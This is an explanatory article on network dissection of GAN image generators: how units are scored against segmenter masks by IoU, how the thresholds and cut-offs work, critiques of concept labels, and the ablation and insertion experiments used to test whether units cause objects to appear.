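# Labelling the units of generative image networks with human concepts, and the limits of labels

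## How a GAN makes an image, and what it means to label a unit

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, learns from a collection of images to make new ones of the same kind. It consists of two neural networks. The generator turns a list of random numbers into an image. The discriminator receives an image and estimates the probability that it came from the collection rather than from the generator. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced the scheme and compared it to a contest between counterfeiters and police, in which each side's progress forces the other to improve.

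A generator can learn to produce images of churches with trees in front of them even if its training data never labelled the trees. To find out how, researchers search the trained network for parts that correspond to things people have words for, such as "tree", "door" or "grey hair", and label the parts with those words.

Training sets the two networks against each other over a single quantity:

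$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

Here $x$ is an image from the collection, $z$ is a random vector, $G(z)$ is the image the generator makes from it, and $D$ is the discriminator's probability. Training adjusts the discriminator to raise the total and the generator to lower it. Ideally, training ends with the generated images having the same distribution as the real ones, so the discriminator can do no better than output one half for every image. After training, engineers discard the discriminator and use the generator alone to make images.

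The only label in this procedure is "real" or "generated". Some other GANs train on annotated images so that a user can request a particular class, but the generators mainly studied in the labelling literature did not. Human categories enter only through the choice of training images. A GAN that makes kitchens, for example, learned from photographs that somebody had already sorted as kitchens, but the ovens and windows in them were not labelled.

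Diffusion models, which make an image by removing noise over many steps, have since replaced GANs as the most advanced image generators. According to the survey *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026), diffusion-based systems now lead at following written instructions, while GANs remain useful where single-step speed and fine control matter more. Some diffusion systems also use adversarial training. *Depth as Time in One-Step Generative Models* (2026) reports that the fast image model FLUX-schnell was trained from a slower diffusion model with the help of a discriminator.

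### One layer of a Progressive GAN

*GAN Dissection* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2018), the first systematic study of a GAN's internal units, examined a generator called Progressive GAN. Karras, Aila and colleagues had named the generator after its training, which starts with 4×4-pixel images and gradually adds layers for larger ones (*Progressive Growing of GANs for Improved Quality, Stability, and Variation*, 2017).

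The GAN that Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) examined in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* starts from a vector of 512 random numbers, called the latent code. Fifteen convolutional layers turn this code into an image of 256×256 pixels. The network receives no other input, so the same code always gives the same image.

This section uses the fourth of these layers, layer4, as a running example. It outputs 512 grids of numbers, each eight high and eight wide. Each grid is a feature map, and the channel that produces it is a unit. To compute one number in a feature map, the layer takes a 3×3 neighbourhood from all 512 maps of the previous layer, multiplies each of those 4,608 numbers by a learned weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a function that shrinks negative values. Each unit uses the same weights at all 64 positions, so a unit is one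 learned rule that the network applies everywhere in the scene.

Positions in the grid roughly correspond to positions in the image. The top-left cell of an 8×8 map corresponds to the top-left block of 32×32 pixels, although later layers spread the cell's influence beyond that block. This correspondence makes it meaningful to ask whether a unit is active where trees will appear.

Bau and colleagues study the generator rather than the discriminator because, they argue, the generator has to represent everything it needs to imitate the collection, whereas the discriminator learns only what separates real images from fake ones.

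### From random vector to style channel in StyleGAN

Much of the later work concerns StyleGAN, which Karras, Laine and Aila (2018) introduced in *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks*. Its generator starts from a learned 4×4 grid with 512 channels, which is the same for every image. The latent code acts on each layer instead of serving as the input to the first.

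An eight-layer mapping network first turns the random vector $z$ into an intermediate code $w$, also 512 numbers long. For each layer of the generator, a learned linear formula then converts $w$ into "styles", which rescale and shift that layer's feature maps. Separate noise inputs add random detail, such as the exact placement of hairs, without changing pose or identity.

The intermediate code addresses a problem with the random one. Suppose the training photographs include no long-haired men. Random vectors follow a fixed distribution, so the generator has to warp the relation between $z$ and appearance so that no vector produces the missing combination. This warping ties hair length to masculinity, and a step through the space of random vectors tends to change both at once. Researchers call such a space entangled. The intermediate code need not follow a preset distribution, so training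 can undo much of the warping. Karras and colleagues expected this to happen because a disentangled code should make realistic images easier to generate, and their measurements showed that the intermediate space was less entangled.

The successor, StyleGAN2, simplified the last stage. In Karras, Laine and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN*, each feature map entering a convolution has a single style number, which scales the weights that read from it:

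$$w'_{ijk} = s_i \cdot w_{ijk}$$

In this formula, $w_{ijk}$ is a convolution weight, not the intermediate code, and $s_i$ is the style number, or style channel, for input feature map $i$. The network then divides the weights for each output map by their overall size, so only the relative sizes of the style numbers matter. Doubling all of them leaves the output practically unchanged, while doubling one increases its feature map's influence relative to the others.

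A StyleGAN2 generator therefore has several places to look for a concept, which Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman (2020) compared in *StyleSpace Analysis*. The sizes below are for a generator of 1024×1024-pixel images.

| Space | What a point in it specifies | Numbers | What one number acts on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z | the random vector | 512 | the mapping network, and through it everything |
| W | one intermediate code for all layers | 512 | the styles of every layer |
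| W+ | a separate intermediate code for each layer | 9,216 | the styles of one layer |
| S, or StyleSpace | the style channels themselves | 9,088 | the scale of a single feature map |

Of the 9,088 style channels, 6,048 act in the convolutions that build up the image, and the other 3,040 act where the generator converts feature maps into colours.

A unit in layer4 has 64 values for each image and can be high on the left and low on the right. A style channel is closely related, but it has one value per image, which scales its whole feature map by the same factor. A label on a unit can therefore refer to a place in the picture, while a label on a style channel refers to the effect of changing that value, even if the effect shows up only in the hair.

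### Containing a tree and representing one

It is tempting to ask whether layer4 contains the information that a tree will appear. It does, and the answer is trivial. Bau and colleagues write the generator as two halves: the early layers compute $r = h(z)$, the output of the chosen layer, and the remaining layers compute the image $x = f(r)$. Anyone who has $r$ can run the remaining layers and look for a tree. By the same reasoning the 512 random numbers contain the tree as well, and nobody would call them an explanation of it. (In StyleGAN the argument needs a small repair. Styles and noise keep entering at later layers, so no single layer's output settles the whole picture; the intermediate code and the noise together do.)

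Whether units can be labelled depends on how the layer encodes a concept, meaning anything visible for which there is a labelled test. Bau and colleagues ask whether the units divide into two groups, so that the concept's appearance at given positions in the feature maps depends mainly on one group and hardly at all on the other. If the appearance of trees depends mainly on a small group, the layer represents trees explicitly. If the information is spread across all 512 units, each contributing a little, no single unit can be accurately labelled "tree". Researchers look for a small group by scoring how well each unit's active area coincides with the concept, and they test it by forcing the units off and on.

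The labelling method began with image classifiers, which take in a photograph and output a category. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) collected photographs in which people had already marked objects, parts, materials, textures and colours. They ran the photographs through a classifier and recorded where each unit was active. They then named each unit after the concept whose marked regions best matched its activity, if the match was good enough.

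They then took a layer of 256 units in the classifier AlexNet and rotated its output, so that each new unit was a random mixture of the old ones. A rotation loses no information, so reversing it before the next layer gives a network that classifies every photograph exactly as before. Yet the number of distinct concepts that matched at least one unit fell by 80%, and smaller rotations caused proportionately smaller drops. This is evidence, at least for AlexNet, against the view of some earlier researchers that single units are no more meaningful than random mixtures of units.

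The same rotation would work on layer4 of a Progressive GAN, since the fifth layer could reverse it. Two generators could therefore make identical images from identical codes even if only one has units that match human concepts. Image quality is therefore not evidence that a generator's units can be labelled, and researchers have to examine the units themselves.

### What changes when the network makes the image

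It is natural to call a unit in a classifier a detector, because it responds to something already in the photograph, such as an aeroplane. A generator's units take their values before the image exists, so they cannot be detecting anything in it. For example, Bau and colleagues (2020) describe unit 381 in a kitchen generator, which is active where lamp shades appear and is one step in the computation that draws them.

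Network Dissection could rely on photographs that people had annotated by hand, but nobody has annotated an image that a generator has just made. In practice, the labels for the probe dataset, the set of images used to decide what a unit stands for, come from a segmenter, an attribute classifier, or people whom researchers ask directly. This labelling happens after training and doesn't change the generator's weights. The labels supervise the analysis, and their source determines which part of it they supervise.

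A segmenter is a network, trained on human-labelled photographs, that assigns concepts to the pixels of an image. The one in *GAN Dissection* covers 336 object classes, 29 parts of large objects and 25 materials. Researchers can lay its output over a unit's feature map to name the unit. They can also use it to measure the effect of an intervention, for instance by counting the tree pixels that remain after they switch off the "tree" units. The segmenter's list of concepts is the label set, so it cannot provide the right name for a unit that represents something outside that list.

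An attribute classifier gives one answer for the whole image, such as whether the face is smiling or has grey hair. Wu and colleagues used 40 of these classifiers, trained on the attribute tags of a collection of celebrity portraits. Their output has no positions to compare, so they are used instead to decide which latent codes count as examples of an attribute. *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing* (2019) generates 500,000 random faces, scores each for an attribute, and keeps the 10,000 highest and 10,000 lowest as candidates. The scores then become labels for the latent codes behind those faces, and a linear model learns to separate the two groups of codes. The linear model never receives the images, so if the classifier confuses grey hair with old age, the linear model cannot correct the error.

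People can also name the units. For a generator of living rooms, Bau and colleagues (2018) showed online workers the images that activated each layer4 unit most strongly, with the active patches highlighted, and asked for one or two words of their own. Five to nine people described each of the 512 units, giving 3,728 labels in total. Their answers depend on which images they see, and the images that activate a unit most strongly may not be typical of it. Bau and colleagues used the exercise as a sanity check on the segmenter, whose names take far less work to produce.

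## Scoring a unit against a segmentation of the image

Bau and colleagues use the term "dissection" for naming units with a segmenter. The method needs only a trained generator, a segmenter and a label set, so it can cover every unit in every layer with no further human work.

### From feature map to name

Take a unit in layer4 of a generator that makes pictures of churches. The procedure for naming it runs as follows.

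1. Generate a sample of images from random latent codes and record the unit's 8×8 feature map for each. The example scores in *GAN Dissection* come from 1,000 images.
2. Run the segmenter on the images. For each concept it produces a mask, which marks the pixels where the segmenter finds that concept.
3. Enlarge each feature map to the size of the image, 256×256, by interpolating between its 64 values.
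4. Set a threshold, and count the unit as "on" at every pixel where the enlarged map exceeds it. These pixels form a second mask.
5. Compute the IoU (intersection over union) of the two masks: the area they share, divided by the area they cover together.
6. Do the same for every concept in the label set. Name the unit after the concept with the highest IoU, provided that this IoU passes a cut-off.

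For unit $u$ and concept $c$ the score is

$$\mathrm{IoU}_{u,c} = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{z}\,\big|(r_u^{\uparrow} > t) \wedge s_c(x)\big|}{\mathbb{E}_{z}\,\big|(r_u^{\uparrow} > t) \vee s_c(x)\big|}$$

where $r_u^{\uparrow}$ is the enlarged feature map, $t$ the threshold and $s_c(x)$ the segmenter's mask for the concept in image $x$. The bars count pixels, and $\mathbb{E}_z$ averages the counts over random latent codes. Because the averaging comes before the division, a "tree" unit that is on in a picture without trees loses score for it.

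The survey *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (2025) describes this step as measuring the correlation between a feature map and a segmented region. This is slightly imprecise, because how far the unit exceeds the threshold doesn't affect the score. The match also cannot be exact, because enlarging an 8×8 map 32 times in each direction produces smooth blobs that cannot follow the outline of a branch or a chair leg.

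The label set also includes concepts that have no word of their own. Bau and colleagues split each object class into the top, bottom, left and right halves of the box around the object, so a unit's label can be "top half of a stove".

### Two ways to set the threshold

The threshold decides how much of the image counts as "on", and the two main papers set it differently. In *GAN Dissection* each pairing of a unit with a concept has its own threshold, chosen on a separate set of images to make the unit's mask as informative as possible about the concept's:

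$$t_{u,c} = \arg\max_t \frac{I(r_u^{\uparrow} > t;\; s_c(x))}{H(r_u^{\uparrow} > t,\; s_c(x))}$$

The numerator is the mutual information of the two masks, which measures how much knowing whether the unit is on at a pixel reduces uncertainty about whether the concept is there. The denominator is their joint entropy, the total uncertainty about the pair. The fraction, called the information quality ratio, is 0 if the masks are unrelated and 1 if each determines the other.

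Suppose trees cover 10% of all pixels. At a high threshold, the unit is on for 1% of pixels, all of them tree. At a lower threshold, it is on for 10% of pixels, and 70% of those are tree. The ratio rises from 0.07 at the high threshold to 0.26 at the lower one, so the rule selects the lower threshold despite the mistakes. The IoU is also higher there, at 0.54 compared with 0.10.

In the 2020 paper, Bau and colleagues give each unit a single threshold for all concepts, set at the level the unit exceeds at 1% of positions across all images. With this threshold, the invented tree unit would score 0.10. Scores from the two papers cannot be compared directly, because the same unit can score differently under each method.

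The cut-offs also differ slightly. *GAN Dissection* counts a label as confident if its IoU is above 0.05, and its comparison of scene types also requires the masks to have a pixel accuracy above 0.75. The 2020 paper requires an IoU above 0.04. The original work on classifiers used the same IoU cut-off as the 2020 paper, but a stricter activation threshold, the top 0.5%.

### How to read a score of 0.04

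An overlap of 4% sounds like a failure to match. Whether it is one depends on the sizes of the two regions. Let $a$ be the share of pixels where the unit is on, $c$ the share that the concept covers, and $p$ the share of the unit's "on" area that lies on the concept. Then

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{ap}{a + c - ap}$$

With the 2020 threshold, $a$ is 1%, and trees again cover 10% of the image. If the unit is on only where there are trees, $p$ is 1, the masks share 1% of the pixels and together cover 10%, and the IoU is 0.10, the maximum. If the unit is on at random places, a tenth of its area falls on trees by chance, so the masks share 0.1% of the pixels and together cover 10.9%, and the IoU is about 0.009. A score of 0.04 is a little over four times the chance score and two-fifths of the maximum. A unit reaches it when 42% of its "on" area lies on trees.

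The same arithmetic gives a different verdict for each size of concept:

| Share of pixels the concept covers | Highest possible IoU | IoU by chance | Share of the unit's "on" area that must lie on the concept to reach 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.00 | 0.005 | 8% |
| 5% | 0.20 | 0.008 | 23% |
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.009 | 42% |
| 20% | 0.05 | 0.010 | 81% |
| 30% | 0.03 | 0.010 | cannot reach it |

So a fixed cut-off is strict for large things and lenient for small ones. A unit can be labelled with a small object even when more than nine-tenths of its "on" area lies elsewhere. Anything that covers over a quarter of the pixels can never be a unit's label. This may explain why a chart of one kitchen generator layer by concept, in *Dissection of Deep Neural Networks* (Bau, 2021), has no walls and includes cabinets only as top and bottom halves, although walls and cabinets fill much of a typical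 kitchen picture. Ceilings, floors and windows appear in the chart as whole objects.

A unit can also score low simply because several units divide a concept between them. If ten units each covered a different tenth of the trees and nothing else, each would have an IoU of 0.10. Unit 314 of the kitchen generator seems to be an example. Bau and colleagues used its peak activation to distinguish 800 generated images with large windows from 800 without. The accuracy was 78.2%, compared with 50% for guessing. Yet the unit was inactive in many images with large windows, presumably because other units had drawn those windows.

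The chance level in the table needs care because it assumes that the unit's mask and the concept's mask are statistically independent. This baseline is common. Ecologists use the same ratio, called the Jaccard index, to measure how much two species' sites overlap, and *Jaccard/Tanimoto similarity test and estimation methods for biological presence-absence data* tests it against independence. But generated rooms have a fixed layout, with the ceiling at the top. A unit that is on near the upper edge of every picture will therefore overlap with "ceiling" more than independence predicts, even if its activity depends only on position. Bau and colleagues found two such units in the first layer of a living-room generator, where almost no other units matched a concept.

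The flexible threshold in *GAN Dissection* has another weakness at low scores, because it doesn't hold $a$ at 1%. An unrelated unit that was on for a random 10% of pixels would score 0.053 against trees, which is over the 0.05 cut-off. The accuracy condition wouldn't exclude it either, if pixel accuracy means, as usual, the share of all pixels on which two masks agree. Two unrelated masks that each cover 10% of pixels agree on 82% of them, mostly because both are empty there. Labels that only just pass in that paper therefore deserve less trust than labels that only just pass under the 1% rule, where an unrelated unit can't score above 0.01 in a large sample. Scores well above the cut-off don't have this problem, and human raters accepted nearly all of the confident labels they were asked about in one generator.

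### What dissection found in generators

The best-known match is unit 65 in layer3 of a dining-room generator, which has an IoU of 0.34 with "table". The tables differ in colour, material, shape, viewpoint and the amount of clutter on them, so the unit doesn't follow one pattern of pixels. In a living-room generator, unit 37 of layer4 has an IoU of 0.29 with "sofa". The same dining-room layer has 31 units that match tables or parts of tables, and the living-room layer has 65 that match sofas, about an eighth of its 512 units.

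The labels that units receive depend on the training images. Generators trained on kitchens have units for stoves, cabinets and the legs of tall stools. A generator trained on conference rooms has separate units for a person's head and body. Bau and colleagues interpret the list of matched concepts as showing what a generator has learned about its scenes.

The matches concentrate in the middle of the network. Bau and colleagues dissected all 14 internal layers of a Progressive GAN trained to generate living rooms. Units for objects and their parts are plentiful from layer4 to layer7, and the variety of these concepts is greatest from layer4 to layer6. From layer10 on, units match materials, edges and colours. In the scene classifier VGG-16, by contrast, which the 2020 paper scored with the same segmenter and thresholds, the last convolutional layer has the most object classes. This difference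 makes sense because a generator still has to render the objects in its later layers, while a classifier only has to name the scene.

The peak in the 2020 paper's kitchen generator is layer5, which has 512 units on a 16×16 grid. Bau and colleagues report 19 object units, 41 part units, one material unit and six colour units there. If these are counts of units, about 87% of the layer has no label. But they may be counts of concepts, which is what the same paper gives for VGG-16 (51 object classes, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours). Bau's chart of a kitchen layer also counts concepts. It lists 14 objects, 33 parts, one material and six colours, on a scale that runs up to 18 units for a single concept. If the 2020 figures also count concepts, more than 67 units have labels.

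The large number of parts is also questionable, because all but one of the 33 parts in Bau's chart are the automatic halves, such as the left half of a stove or the right half of the floor. A generator could well assemble a stove from halves, but it could also have units that prefer one side of the picture, and a score against "right half of the floor" can't distinguish between the two. The scoring method can't fully explain the number of parts, though, since whole objects outnumbered parts by more than two to one in VGG-16, which was scored against the same halves.

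Scores can also compare generators. Bau and colleagues dissected three versions of Progressive GAN. The first was a baseline. The second added minibatch statistics, which give the discriminator a measure of how much the images in a batch vary, so that it can penalise a generator for repeating the same picture. The third also normalised the values at each position of a feature map. Adding minibatch statistics increased the number of object, part and material types with at least one matching unit by more than 40%. Normalisation then raised the number of matching units by 19%. Image quality also improved at each step. As a bedroom generator trained, it gained more object units, with more varied names and a higher average IoU.

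Three versions of one design are weak evidence for a general link between good images and nameable units, and Bau and colleagues warn against using their method to rank GANs by quality. Others have since used the number of nameable units as a supporting measure. In *Diverse Image Generation via Self-Conditioned GANs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2020) trained a generator on images grouped by the discriminator's own features, without human labels. It had more units with an IoU above 0.04 than an ordinary GAN, and about as many as a GAN trained with human class labels.

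A user can ask such a generator for an image from a particular group, so Liu and colleagues dissected one layer again under each of 20 group conditions. Of its 1,024 units, 663 changed their concept between conditions. Some units that drew people in one group drew trees in another, while units for water and sky tended to keep their concepts. In the GAN trained on human class labels, 562 of 1,024 units changed. A unit's name therefore depends on the images used to score it. If a unit draws people half the time and trees the other half, averaging over all conditions would give it either one of the two names with a mediocre score or no name at all.

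### Are single units better than random mixtures?

All of this assumes that units are the right things to score. The output of a layer at one position is a list of numbers, one per unit, which can be treated as a point in a space with one axis per unit. If meaningful directions are everywhere in that space, then any direction will match some concept, and the fact that the axes do so is unremarkable. Bau and colleagues, in *Network Dissection*, set this hypothesis against another: that matches are unusual, and that training happens to line concepts up with individual units. The rotation of AlexNet's 256-unit layer was their test between the two. Each new unit is a weighted sum of all the old ones,

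$$r'_i = \sum_j Q_{ij}\, r_j$$

where $Q$ is a rotation drawn at random, with every rotation equally likely. If meaningful directions were everywhere, the rotated units would match different concepts from before but about as many of them. The 80% drop counts against that.

Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, added two checks. They repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two AlexNets, one trained on scenes and one on objects, and found that the units became far less nameable in both. To test whether a network could learn from the rotated layer, rather than merely undo the rotation, they froze the lower layers, then reset and retrained the top three. The rotated units were still nearly as useful to the network as the original ones. Retraining raised accuracy on scenes from 50.3% to 51.9% with the original layer and to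 51.7% with the rotated one.

In one such comparison, reported in Bau's thesis, 72 concepts matched a unit before the rotation and 18 after it. The number of objects fell most, from 32 to 5, while the number of textures fell from 25 to 10. This suggests that a random mixture of units can often match a texture such as "dotted" or "honeycombed" but seldom an object such as "car".

Those 18 concepts are also a better measure of chance than the 0.009 in the worked example. Random mixtures share the properties that make real feature maps easy to match by accident, such as smooth blobs and a tendency to respond in certain parts of the frame, and they are compared with the same set of labels. In AlexNet, a cut-off of 0.04 admits a quarter as many concepts for random mixtures as for real units. Most of the names hold up in this comparison, though a weak match to a texture should carry little weight.

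No one appears to have published the same test on a GAN. *GAN Dissection* doesn't include one, and Bau's thesis covers the rotation in its chapter on classifiers. The test would take little computation, since it only involves rotating the 512 values at each position of layer4, enlarging and thresholding the rotated maps, and scoring them against the existing masks. One reason to expect a drop is that a generator, like a classifier, applies its nonlinear function to each unit separately, so training does not treat all directions alike. But alignment is sensitive to details of design. When Zhou and colleagues gave AlexNet batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's values during training, the number of matched concepts fell markedly while accuracy rose slightly. They suspect that the rescaling lets a network rotate its layers more freely as it learns. Progressive GAN has its own form of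 normalisation, so the AlexNet result can't be assumed to apply to it.

### Freiesleben's objections

In *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023), the philosopher of science Timo Freiesleben argues in detail against reading concepts into single units. He holds that part of a network represents a concept only if it is active when the concept is present, and if removing or changing that part removes or changes the concept's role in the network's output. He applies this test to the 2017 work on classifiers and concludes that it falls short on both conditions.

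A unit can detect a concept well and still have a low IoU, so Freiesleben is too harsh in reading the best example units' IoU of about 0.30 as a match of only 30%. With the threshold at the top 0.5% of activations, no concept that covers more than about 1.7% of the pixels can reach 0.30, however well the unit detects it, and for one that covers 10% the maximum is 0.05. Unit 150 of VGG-16, for example, has an IoU of just 9% with "airplane". But when Bau and colleagues tested it on ImageNet, a collection of photographs that the network had not seen in training, a simple threshold on that one unit separated airliners and warplanes from the other classes with a balanced accuracy of 85.6%.

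Freiesleben also objects that the cut-off of 0.04 comes without an explanation, and this objection stands. The only defence in the 2017 papers is that other cut-offs change the number of named units but not the ranking of the networks. That supports a statement such as "ResNet has more concept units than AlexNet", but not the statement that a particular unit represents lamps. The worked example provides a reason after the fact, since 0.04 is at least four times chance for any concept under the 1% rule. It also shows that the cut-off is easy to meet for small objects. For those, it would be better to report $p$, the share of the unit's "on" area that lies on the concept, alongside the IoU.

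Many units can share a label. In the ResNet classifier, up to 37 units match "airplane", while most units match nothing and only about a quarter of the concepts match any unit. In one generator layer, 65 units match "sofa". These counts refute the claim that each concept has its own unit, but they are compatible with *GAN Dissection*, which requires only a group of units per concept. Sharing also explains some of the low scores, because units that divide the sofas between them can't each cover all the sofas. It is still misleading to speak of "the table unit", and an eighth of a layer is too many units to call a small group.

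The most serious objection is the demand that a unit play a functional role, because no overlap score can show that it does. A unit might be active wherever there are trees yet contribute nothing to producing them. For classifiers, the evidence comes from removing units. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, found that removing any single unit leaves overall accuracy intact but significantly reduces accuracy on particular classes. Freiesleben considers this damage small, putting the average loss at around 8% for the affected class, and infers that removing even all 37 airplane units would probably have little effect on ResNet's recognition of airplanes.

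The 2020 paper makes that inference doubtful, because it found that small groups of units can matter a great deal even if single units do not. Bau and colleagues ranked the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16 by how much removing each one hurt the recognition of ski resorts. The top four were units for snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing those four lowered accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes from 81.4% to 64.0%, where guessing gives 50%. Removing the top 20 lowered it to 53.5%, while accuracy over all 365 kinds of scene fell only from 53.3% to 52.6%. When they instead kept the top 20 and removed the other 492, ski-resort accuracy was still 77.7%. Results for the other scene classes were similar.

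This experiment still falls short of what Freiesleben asks for. It selects units by their importance to a scene and then looks up their names, so it shows that the snow unit matters for recognising ski resorts, but not whether the network can still represent snow without it. A scene classifier has no output that would show this, and Bau acknowledges in his thesis that the evidence from classifiers is circumstantial. A generator does allow this kind of test, because anyone can switch off its tree units and count the tree pixels that remain. Freiesleben expects generative models to be the more promising place to look for concepts, and calls *GAN Dissection* "a strong step in the right direction" for studying units in this way.

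## Switching units off and on to test causation

A "tree" unit can match the trees in an image without helping to draw them, because all the units in layer4 depend on the same latent code. Suppose two units take their input from the same map in the previous layer, and both are active wherever trees will appear. Both get the same IoU with "tree", but only the first helps to draw trees, because the next layer gives it a large weight and gives the second a weight close to zero. A unit may also be active at trees because it draws something that accompanies them, such as the shade underneath.

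Bau and colleagues therefore treat a match between a unit and a concept as a reason to run an experiment. They change the unit's value from the one the latent code gave it and measure how the image changes. This experiment provides the kind of evidence of a functional role that Freiesleben found missing from overlap scores.

### Ablation, insertion and the average causal effect

Take a set $U$ of units and a set $P$ of positions in the 8×8 grid. Ablation replaces the values of those units at those positions with zero. Insertion replaces them with high constants, $k$. All the other values in the layer, written $r_{\overline{U,P}}$, stay as they were, and the remaining layers $f$ compute a new image from the altered output:

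$$x_a = f(0,\; r_{\overline{U,P}}) \qquad\qquad x_i = f(k,\; r_{\overline{U,P}})$$

The constant depends on the unit and the object. For doors, it is the unit's average value at positions where the generated images contain a door, with more weight given to positions the door fills than to those it only touches.

Running the segmenter on both images shows how much of the concept each contains. The average causal effect, or ACE, is the difference:

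$$\delta_{U \to c} = \mathbb{E}_{z,P}[s_c(x_i)] - \mathbb{E}_{z,P}[s_c(x_a)]$$

The causal effect is the share of pixels that show concept $c$ with the units on, minus the share with the units off, averaged over latent codes and positions. Bau and colleagues divide this difference by the concept's share in unaltered images so that rare objects can be compared with common ones.

Here are three invented sets of units in a generator whose unaltered images are 10% tree:

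| Set | Trees with units on | Trees with units off | ACE | ACE divided by 10% | Share of tree pixels removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 34% | 4% | 0.30 | 3.0 | 60% |
| B | 40% | 10% | 0.30 | 3.0 | 0% |
| C | 10% | 10% | 0 | 0 | 0% |

Set C could have an excellent IoU and still play no part in drawing trees. Sets A and B have the same ACE, but the generator draws just as many trees without set B, presumably because other units draw them. A high ACE therefore shows that a set can change the amount of tree in the picture, but not that the generator depends on the set. The last column measures that dependence, which Bau and colleagues also report in their removal experiments.

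### Finding a set of units

Objects usually depend on several units together, and nobody can test every combination: 512 units contain about $4 \times 10^{35}$ different sets of 20. Bau and colleagues replace the choice between "in" and "out" with a dial for each unit, $\alpha_u$, that runs from 0 to 1. A partial ablation multiplies the unit's value by $1-\alpha_u$. A partial insertion moves the value a fraction $\alpha_u$ of the way towards its constant:

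$$x'_a = f\big((1-\alpha)\odot r_P,\; r_{\overline{P}}\big) \qquad x'_i = f\big(\alpha \odot k + (1-\alpha)\odot r_P,\; r_{\overline{P}}\big)$$

Here $r_P$ is the output of all 512 units at the chosen positions, $r_{\overline{P}}$ is their output everywhere else, and $\odot$ means that each unit has its own multiplier. The search then looks for the dial settings that solve

$$\alpha^* = \arg\min_{\alpha}\big(-\delta_{\alpha \to c} + \lambda \lVert \alpha \rVert_2\big)$$

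The first term favours a large causal effect, and the second penalises large settings. The weight $\lambda$ determines how much the effect must grow to justify a given increase in the settings.

Each dial starts at the unit's IoU with the concept divided by the highest IoU of any unit, so the best match starts at 1. Stochastic gradient descent then adjusts the dials between 0 and 1, using random latent codes and positions. Most positions are useless for a rare object, since no setting produces, for example, a door in the sky. Half of the training positions therefore already contain the object, and the other half would gain it if all 512 units were set to their constants. At the end, Bau and colleagues keep the 20 largest settings and set the rest to zero.

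Bau and colleagues fixed the number of units at 20 to compare objects and generators on equal terms, so the number is not a finding about the network. The penalty on the overall length of $\alpha$ doesn't supply a natural cut-off either, because it shrinks the settings without pushing individual ones to exactly zero.

### Removing trees

The best-known removal experiment chose units by their overlap score instead of this search. In the 2020 paper, Bau and colleagues ranked the layer4 units of a church generator by their IoU with "tree" and ablated the top 20. Over 10,000 random images, the number of tree pixels fell by 53.3%, leaving almost half of them. Ablating larger sets removed more, and buildings and other objects stayed as they were. So the overlap score does select units that have a causal effect, although it cannot establish causation.

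Where a tree disappears, the altered image shows the wall and windows that seem to have been behind it. Bau and colleagues take this as a sign that the generator computes more of the scene than it displays, including parts of buildings that trees will cover. They may be right, but the image alone isn't enough to establish this. Layer4's grid is coarse, and later layers produce the details of a window. Once the tree units are set to zero, those layers have to fill the gap using whatever the other units contain, and they might extend the neighbouring wall into it. Checking whether the building units were already active behind the tree before the ablation could distinguish the two explanations.

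The same segmenter chose the tree units and counted the tree pixels, so the measurement is partly circular. If the segmenter mistakes some other plant for a tree, the error affects both the units' label and the measured effect. It might also fail to recognise a tree that ablation has only distorted, and count it as removed. The gradient search adds another risk, because researchers also construct images that fool a network by adjusting numbers to change its output. The search uses one set of unit settings for all images, which leaves little room to exploit the segmenter's quirks, and the tree experiment avoids the problem because it selected its units by IoU. The published examples show trees shrinking or vanishing beside intact churches, which also makes it unlikely that the effect is mainly a segmentation error, though they don't confirm the exact percentage.

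### When an object will not go away

Bau and colleagues used the search to find 20 units for each of five objects in a generator of conference rooms, then measured how much of each object was removed over 1,000 images when they ablated its units. Ablation erased most of the people, curtains and windows. Tables and chairs became smaller and sparser but rarely disappeared.

The same object can be easy to remove from one generator and hard to remove from another. Windows were easy to remove from conference rooms, but in bedrooms they were as hard to remove as chairs were from conference rooms. In some types of scene, windows only shrank or were replaced by similar-looking things such as paintings. Bau and colleagues suggest that an object is harder to remove when the training images leave less choice about including it. Chairs are part of what makes a room a conference room, and building codes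 require windows in bedrooms. Counting the windows in each set of training photographs would be an obvious first test of this hypothesis.

A simpler explanation is that 20 units are too few. For instance, removing 20 of the living-room generator's 65 sofa units would leave 45 in place. Large windows also often appear while the kitchen generator's unit 314 is inactive, which suggests that other units can produce them.

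The general problem is an old one in the philosophy of causation. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, illustrates it with two children who throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment. Either rock alone would have broken the bottle, so removing one changes nothing, and a removal test would count neither as a cause. Mueller argues that ablating one component at a time systematically misses such causes, and recommends also forcing inactive components on. Insertion does this, which is a reason to report it separately from ablation. Ablation alone would have missed Set B in the table above. Mueller adds that causes in a neural network often add up instead of duplicating one another, in which case ablating any one of them has a measurable effect. The tree units seem to fit this pattern, since ablating larger sets removed more of the trees.

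Networks can also compensate for damage. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers switch off one attention layer of a language model (a layer that moves information between words), another layer increases its effect. The change in the output then understates what the missing layer did in the intact network. According to the literature review in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026), some of this compensation comes from a normalisation step that rescales the values passing through the network. Progressive GAN also normalises its feature maps, which could help keep a chair in the image when its strongest units are switched off, though this is speculation.

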